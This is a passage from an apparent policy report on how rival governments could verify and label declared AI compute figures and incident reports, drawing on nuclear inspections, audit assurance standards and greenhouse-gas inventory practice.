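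For example, let λ be 10 per cent, S be 5, A be 40 and k be 1. The condition becomes 0.5 + 4.5τ ≥ 3, so the agreement holds only if τ is at least 56 per cent. If spies and satellites can raise τ to only 30 per cent, the states need inspections. But inspections may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. If the improvement is too large, that state will be tempted to break the agreement and exploit its advantage, and the other state will refuse to let inspectors in.

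Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered battleships and other large warships, whose construction states could verify through espionage.

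Satellites can see data centres, so states might find it easier to agree on a limit on data-centre capacity than on a limit on training, although a capacity limit would not control what the chips did. To check a training limit thoroughly, inspectors would want access to code, data and checkpoints. A stolen checkpoint would give a rival state the model, and a floor plan of the data centre would help it prepare an attack.

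Supporters of AI verification reply that a check can give inspectors an answer without showing them the secrets behind it. Nuclear scientists have worked on the same idea. Ifft describes an "information barrier", a box that measures an object, compares the measurements with agreed criteria for a nuclear warhead and shows only a green or red light, storing no information. The criteria could be features common to all warheads, such as weapons-grade plutonium, or a template taken from a real warhead.

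Scher and Thiergart suggest that the sealed part of a chip could also confirm that the tested AI model is the one in use. They also consider an AI system, trusted by both governments, that could examine a model and report only its conclusion. Baker and colleagues would reduce the intrusion further by checking only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

These proposals could reduce the trade-off but not remove it. The state being inspected has to trust the box with its secrets, and the inspectors have to trust the light, so neither side can build the box alone. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. Even a perfect box would protect only the code, data and model. The inspectors would still learn where the data centres are and roughly how many chips they contain.

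The methods that states could introduce soonest may be among the most threatening. A private interview with an engineer, for example, gives the other state a chance to recruit a spy. If two governments wanted a training limit before sealed chips were ready, each would have to demand access from the other that it would hesitate to grant itself.

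## What an honest label for a declared figure must state

A rival government that knows which level of assurance it needs still has to find out which level it received, and it can't learn that from the letterhead on the declaration. The sending government could show the level with a *label*, a short standard form attached to each declared figure that states who checked the figure, what they did and what they concluded.

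Each part of a declaration should have its own label, because a single label, though simpler, would usually be wrong about something. Suppose the invented company declares the compute figure in claim (a), 70 megawatts of data-centre capacity and a list of incidents. Inspectors metered the power, an audit firm gave limited assurance on the compute, and nobody checked the incidents. A single label would overstate the assurance for the incidents or understate it for the megawatts. IAASB already lets a practitioner give a separate conclusion, at its own level of assurance, on each part of a statement, and its *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include a model report that combines limited and reasonable assurance.

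Figures from earlier years need labels too. In another of the model reports, the checker had examined only the climate section of the previous year's figures, and it tells readers that the rest had no assurance. If a rival calculates a growth rate from this year's verified compute and last year's relayed compute, that growth rate is unverified.

### Ten entries

The table lists ten entries for a label and compares them with the contents that ISAE 3000 requires in an assurance report.

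| Entry | What the reader learns | Does ISAE 3000 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition used | What the company counted | Yes, as the criteria |
| Who measured | Who worked out the figure | Yes |
| Who checked, and who paid them | Whether the checker had a reason to please someone | The checker, yes; the fee, no |
| Steps performed | How hard the checker looked | Yes, as a summary |
| Evidence from outside the company | How much of the evidence the company could have altered | No |
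| What the checker did not examine | Where an error could remain | Only in part |
| Form of conclusion | Whether the checker gave an opinion, found nothing wrong or concluded nothing | Yes |
| Error range | How far the true value could be from the figure | Only as a description of significant limitations |
| Date | When the check ended | Yes |
| What would make the label lapse | When to stop relying on it | No |

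The standard requires checkers to state that they comply with independence rules, but not to say who paid them. Formal credentials don't establish independence, since the auditors in Gujarat had certificates too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to disclose their financial relationships, and the label can state who paid the checker in one line.

The share of outside evidence is hard to express as a percentage, because different kinds of evidence, such as a sealed meter and an invoice, can't be added together. For training compute, the checker can instead state which of the four inputs (chips, speed, utilisation and running time) someone outside the company confirmed. An invoice that the supplier wrote but the company handed over should not count as outside confirmation.

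The last entry fills a gap in the audit standard. The IAASB requires checkers to respond if they later learn of facts that might have changed their report, but it doesn't require them to look for any. A reader of a two-year-old report therefore can't tell whether it still holds. A label should state when it lapses, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. The compute used in a finished run doesn't change, but the label should lapse if someone discovers altered logs or if the company resumes training the model.

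The label should state the conclusion above the steps. When a checker has to decline to give a conclusion, the IAASB model report omits the summary of work, presumably because readers could mistake a long list of steps for a good result. A documentary review can report only its steps, so its label has to list them, but the reader should see "Conclusion: none" before reading that officials performed five steps.

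### Error range and strength of evidence

Greenhouse-gas inventories are a good model for the error range. Countries estimate the uncertainty of their figures, usually as a range with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. When a figure is the product of several inputs with independent errors, the inventory guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combine the percentage errors like this:

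total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …).

Suppose the invented company knows its number of chips to within 1 per cent, their speed to within 2, the running time to within 1 and the utilisation to within 8. The total error is √(1 + 4 + 1 + 64), or about 8 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the utilisation. If the chips' activity counters reduced the utilisation error to 4 per cent, the total would fall to about 5.

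The size of the error affects what the checker can conclude. The recalculated figure was 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. With an error of 8 per cent, the true value could be as low as 1.44 × 10^26 and the declared figure of 1.6 × 10^26 could be 11 per cent too high, so the checker couldn't state that the declared figure is right to within ten per cent. With an error of 5 per cent, the true value is at least 1.48 × 10^26 and the declared figure is at most 8 per cent too high, so the checker could state this.

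The label should therefore give both the error range and the size of error that the checker treated as material. *The Importance of Quantifying Uncertainty* (2017) supports this, reporting an experiment on company accounts in which investors who saw both numbers judged a precise estimate significantly more reliable than an imprecise one. Neither number protects against fraud, because a forged log can produce a narrow range around a false figure.

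A government may also want to say how likely it thinks a claim is to be true. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the American intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, separates *likelihood*, the chance that something is so, from *confidence*, which reflects how good the evidence and reasoning are. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Likelihood has a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Analysts may not put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

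The distinction is even more useful between rivals, because likelihood depends on what the speaker believed beforehand. Suppose a ministry is 90 per cent sure that its company is honest, then carries out a documentary review with an evidential strength of 1.4. It is now 93 per cent sure and could sincerely call the declaration "very likely" to be true. A rival that started at 50 per cent should be only 58 per cent sure after the same review, even if it rules out collusion. The label should describe the evidence, which both sides can use, and put any statement of likelihood in a separate sentence.

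### What to write when there is no number

Inventory experts call the codes that replace missing numbers in greenhouse-gas inventories *notation keys*. The main ones are:

- NO, for an activity that does not occur in the country;
- NE, for emissions that exist but that the country has not estimated;
- IE, for emissions that the country has included elsewhere in the inventory;
- C, for confidential information;
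- NA, for an activity that does not produce the gas in question.

A label for AI figures needs separate keys for at least three cases. "Not checked" means that the company gave an answer and nobody tested it. "Not known" means that the sending government has no answer, perhaps because the company never recorded its utilisation. "Withheld" means that the government has the answer and won't share it. A rival government could ask for a check in the first case and for better records in the second, but in the third it has to bargain or draw its own conclusions. If the label leaves all three blank, a government that is withholding an answer can appear to have poor records instead.

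A label for "none" must likewise state whether no incidents happened or the government knows of none. Between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email, Australia's government could truthfully have declared "no known AI incidents", but "no incidents" would have been false because the break-in had happened without the government hearing of it.

Climate negotiators also limited countries' ability to hide emissions under the label NE ("not estimated"). Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, a country may call a category too small to estimate only if it probably accounts for less than 0.05 per cent of national emissions, and all such categories together must stay below 0.1 per cent. The rules also set a limit in tonnes, and developing countries that need flexibility get looser limits. States could similarly cap the share of a national compute total that is labelled "not checked". The cap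 would be less reliable for AI, because it depends on a reasonable guess at the size of the unchecked part, and companies can change how much computing they do much faster than a country can change its cement industry.

### "Declared" and "all"

The IAEA separates correctness from completeness with one word in the conclusions it publishes each year about the states it inspects. It concludes for some states that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and for others that *all* nuclear material did. To use "all", the agency must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It draws that conclusion only for states that have also accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency's governing board approved the model for these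 protocols in 1997, after inspectors had found undeclared activities in Iraq and the inconsistencies in North Korea.

A "declared" conclusion means that the agency hasn't done, or hasn't been able to do, the work needed to support a broader conclusion. It is not an accusation against the state.

AI labels could borrow both words, "declared" and "all". Claim (a) concerns the declared run and claim (b) concerns all runs, so each needs its own label, even if both labels appear in the same letter and the same checker worked on both claims. A government that had checked only the declared run could not write "all" without lying, and a rival could see immediately which conclusion it had received.

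### Claims (a) and (b) at all four levels

For claim (a), some entries are the same at every level. The definition is "operations in the main training of the identified run, without refinement", and the company did the measuring. The label lapses if someone finds altered records or if the two governments change the counting rules. The other entries might read as follows.

| Claim (a): 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Pass-through reporting | Documentary review | Limited assurance | Independently verified attestation |
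|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | None | None | Nothing found to suggest an error above 10% | In our opinion, correct to within 10% |
| Checked by | Nobody | Ministry officials | An audit firm | Inspectors from several countries |
| Paid by | Not applicable | The ministry | The company | Both governments |
| Steps | None | Compared invoices with the log; recalculated the figure twice | The same, plus electricity bills and questions to three engineers | Counted chips; metered power; repeated 10 of 1,000 stretches of the run |
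| Confirmed outside the company | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; the company supplied the bills | Number of chips; running time; operations in the repeated stretches |
| Not examined | Everything | Whether the records are genuine | The company's controls; the chips' activity counters | The other 990 stretches |
| Error range | Not known | Not known | 8% either way | 5% either way |
| Date | 14 July (receipt) | 20 August | 30 September | 15 October |

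The documentary review and the limited assurance engagement look the same in the row on outside evidence, which may surprise a reader who assumed that an audit firm had sought evidence from the power company. The firm could have done so, and its label would then list one more input.

Claim (b) has no error range because it is a yes-or-no statement. Its label should instead give the chance that the check would miss a hidden run. The same parties do the checking and pay for it as for claim (a).

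| Claim (b): no other run above 10^26 FLOP | Pass-through reporting | Documentary review | Limited assurance | Independently verified attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | None | None; an executive said there was no other run | Nothing found to suggest another run on registered chips; no conclusion on other chips | In our opinion, the company made no other run above the line |
| Steps | None | Asked the executive | Asked customers to confirm the chips' use on 3 of the other 91 days | Tracked chips from the factory; inspected every known site; repeated samples of the work there |
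| Chips covered | None | None | Those in the company's register | All, except a few older ones |
| Not examined | Everything | Logs for the other 91 days; chips outside the register | The other 88 days; chips outside the register | Older chips that inspectors could not trace, too few for such a run |
| Chance of missing a hidden run | Not known | Not known | 4 to 5% on registered chips; not known elsewhere | About 10% on all chips |
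| Lapses if | The company corrects its statement | The company corrects its statement | Someone finds a chip missing from the register | Someone finds an untracked site |

The 10 per cent in the last column is illustrative, because nobody can do such a check yet. The second-to-last row can mislead a hasty reader, because limited assurance has the lower chance of missing a run, but only on the chips that a dishonest company would avoid using. A label should therefore always include the words that follow the number.

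Diplomats will want something shorter than a table. For claim (b) at limited assurance, a one-line version could read "No sign of another run above 10^26 FLOP on registered chips (limited assurance, 30 September); other chips not checked." The restriction belongs in the sentence itself because anyone who copies the sentence into another document may well omit the notes.

### Adding figures up and passing them on

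Governments will often send national totals, and a total should be labelled with the assurance level of its weakest material part. Suppose a country declares 700 megawatts of AI data centres. Inspectors metered 660 of them, and the ministry relays one company's unverified figure for the remaining 40. An error of ten per cent, or 70 megawatts, would matter to the rival state.

The declared 40 megawatts are immaterial only if other evidence limits how wrong that figure could be. If the company exaggerated, the error doesn't matter, because removing all 40 would lower the total by less than 70. But if the company understated its capacity, the declared figure doesn't limit the error, and the company might have 400. If the power company confirms that the site's grid connection can carry no more than 100 megawatts, the total can be at most 60 too low, and the ministry can reasonably label the whole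 as independently verified. Without that evidence, the total has the status of a relayed statement.

This rule is harsh on a country that has verified nearly everything. The government can honestly soften the effect by stating how much was verified and how much was not, for example "660 of 700 megawatts independently verified; 40 not checked".

Relaying a figure through more offices never raises its level of assurance. To add anything, a ministry has to do some work of its own. The IAASB requires a practitioner who uses another practitioner's work to evaluate whether that work is adequate. A ministry that did the same could record the evaluation on the label as an additional step.

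But relaying can make a label less useful. A limited assurance conclusion means little without the summary of work, so a ministry that withholds the summary should say so on the label. A ministry that received only a redacted report, as may happen in Illinois, should say that too.

### Do readers notice the difference?

Labels are useful only if readers respond to them, and experiments with investors give mixed results. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) compared 110 experienced auditors with 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. The participants read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its target for saving water. Some saw an auditor's report that gave limited assurance, expressed no opinion and described the work as "substantially less in scope" than an examination. The others saw a report that gave reasonable assurance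 and an opinion. They all then rated their confidence in the disclosure from 1 to 11.

| Average rating | Auditors, reasonable | Auditors, limited | Students, reasonable | Students, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall confidence | 7.5 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Is it accurate? | 7.6 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Is it complete? | 7.2 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

The students could tell the levels apart, but they lowered their confidence for limited assurance only about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups agreed closely about reasonable assurance, but the students trusted limited assurance significantly more. This suggests that "limited assurance" sounds better to outsiders than to the people who provide it, though it doesn't prove the students wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues use the auditors as a benchmark because nobody knows the correct rating.

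The last two rows combine averages the study gives separately for two styles of company report. At both levels, the students thought the disclosure was less likely to be complete than accurate. The study reports no test of this difference, but the difference fits the case for separate labels, because people seem able to judge accuracy and completeness separately when asked about each.

Other experiments found little or no difference between the levels. Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, used an online service to recruit 259 Americans with some investing experience. They read a fictional company's greenhouse-gas figures with limited assurance, reasonable assurance or a hybrid report that covered two of the four figures at each level. They found the figures about equally credible in every case. When asked how reliable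 management's report was as a whole, they distinguished limited from reasonable assurance, but generally rated the hybrid about the same as either. This suggests that if a declaration mixes levels, a note at the end explaining which figure had which level wouldn't be enough.

*Financial Statement User Perceptions of Alternative Forms of Assurance on XBRL* describes tests of seven kinds of assurance on machine-readable company accounts, with individual investors in the United States and the Netherlands. The investors rated limited assurance lower than reasonable assurance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experiments that Sheldon reviews had mixed results. In a 1998 study by Gay and colleagues, auditors, company secretaries and shareholders could all tell that an audit gave more assurance than a review. In a 2003 study by Hasan and colleagues, shareholders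 could distinguish three of four versions of a lower-assurance report from the higher level. Hodge and colleagues (2009) found no overall effect of assurance level on readers' confidence in sustainability reports.

Wording probably explains some of the disagreement. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, tested sentences that compare the amount of evidence and assurance at the two levels. Without those sentences, readers could not tell limited from reasonable assurance. When only the limited-assurance report had them, as the standards required, only readers who knew more about assurance could tell the difference. When both reports had them, readers who knew less could too.

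Every label should list all four levels of assurance and mark the one that applies, so that a reader who sees "limited assurance" also sees the levels above and below it.

Readers may also notice the level of assurance without acting on it. Schneider (2020), in *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?*, compared groups who received different levels of assurance from an accountant, including compilations, reviews and audits. His conclusions imply that the level affected how risky people thought an investment was, but not how much they invested. A foreign ministry might likewise read the label correctly, adjust its assessment and still do what it had already planned.

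None of these participants was an intelligence analyst reading a rival's declaration. Analysts would be more suspicious and better trained, but the ministers they brief may resemble the MBA students. Bhaskar and colleagues required participants to correctly answer questions about the assurance report before giving their ratings, and few ministers will have had to do that.

### How governments could misuse labels

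The most obvious abuse is to claim a higher level than the work supports. A shared definition of each level makes this easier to expose. The IAASB has a similar safeguard for its own standard, ISAE 3000. A checker who has to use wording set by law may mention the standard only if the report contains every required element. Even with shared definitions, someone has to repeat some of the checks. ISAE 3000 helps with this by requiring checkers to keep a file that an experienced colleague with no connection to the job could follow.

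Suppose a government sends 40 labelled figures a year, four of them with inflated levels, and a second team re-checks eight at random. The chance that it misses all four is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39,

so it would catch at least one about 61 per cent of the time. If only one label is inflated, the team will miss it 80 per cent of the time. Random re-checks are therefore better at stopping routine exaggeration than at catching a single important lie. The states could decide to re-check the most important labels every year, but the second team would still mostly be reading the first team's file, and would learn little if the company had deceived the first team.

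Who runs the second team also matters. Brundage and colleagues suggest that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. A national body of that kind could discipline a careless audit firm, but it would have trouble disciplining its own country's foreign ministry, for the same reasons a rival state discounts that ministry's reports.

Two governments can also, in good faith, use the same words for different things. American accountants call a limited assurance engagement a "review" and a reasonable assurance engagement an "examination", though to most readers an examination doesn't sound more thorough than a review. An earlier international standard called the two levels "moderate" and "high", but in the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, "limited" is the lowest level and "moderate" is the one above it. They found late in their work that someone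 had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and that security engineers use the abbreviation AAL for something else. The usual Chinese terms for limited and reasonable assurance use *baozheng*, a word for assurance that also means a guarantee, which auditors do not give.

The two sides could agree on definitions in both languages, then test them by having each side's checkers label the same dozen invented cases. The negotiators would discuss every case where the labels differed. This would remove most honest misunderstandings. It couldn't make the two sides equally strict, because what counts as "meaningful" assurance is still a matter of judgement, and a state could do the least work that the agreed definition allows.

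An honest label may also reveal too much, both to a dishonest company and to the rival. Greenhouse-gas inventories offer a partial solution. A country can combine a single factory's confidential figure with others so that the total still includes it, and reviewers can ask to see the details under confidentiality rules. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies' boards, and sometimes regulators, to receive the full audit report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version.

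The sending government could mark an entry in its declaration "withheld", give the reason and say who has seen the full version. It could also give the rival a hash of the full label, so that nobody could rewrite it undetected before a later inspection. The rival would still have to decide how to interpret the missing entry. If it always treats "withheld" as a sign of guilt, honest governments with real secrets will stop marking entries this way and leave the figures out altogether, but if it never does, a dishonest government can withhold whatever would expose it.

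A low label can be just as dishonest as an inflated one. A ministry that suspects a company of lying may choose not to investigate, relay the figure as "not checked" and point to the label if the figure turns out to be false. The states could prevent some of this by agreeing on a minimum level of checking for each kind of figure, so that the sender cannot choose "not checked" for a figure that its rival depends on. The label could also include a signed statement that the ministry knows of no reason to doubt the figure. Neither measure stops officials from deliberately avoiding evidence that a figure is false, for example by leaving an email unopened so that they can truthfully sign the statement.

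The choice of assurance level may itself influence readers. Bhaskar and colleagues found weak evidence that students thought better of managers who had chosen reasonable assurance. Sheldon found that limited assurance made a company's report seem more reliable if its emissions were low and less reliable if they were high, possibly because the wording showed that management could have paid for more assurance. The label should therefore state whether a law set the level or somebody chose it.

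A public record of corrections would, over several years, help with most of these abuses. For each figure that proved wrong, it would list the old and new values, the label at the time, who found the error and how long that took. If one government's "not checked" figures kept turning out too low, its rival could see the pattern and adjust for it. The record should distinguish errors the sender reported from those others exposed. Otherwise a careful government that corrects 20 small mistakes will look worse than a careless one that corrects none.

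The record can only contain errors that somebody found, so ten years without a correction to claim (b) would prove little on their own. The labels from those years show how many of the country's chips anyone had looked at, which would help the rival judge whether the claim was true each time or nobody could check it.
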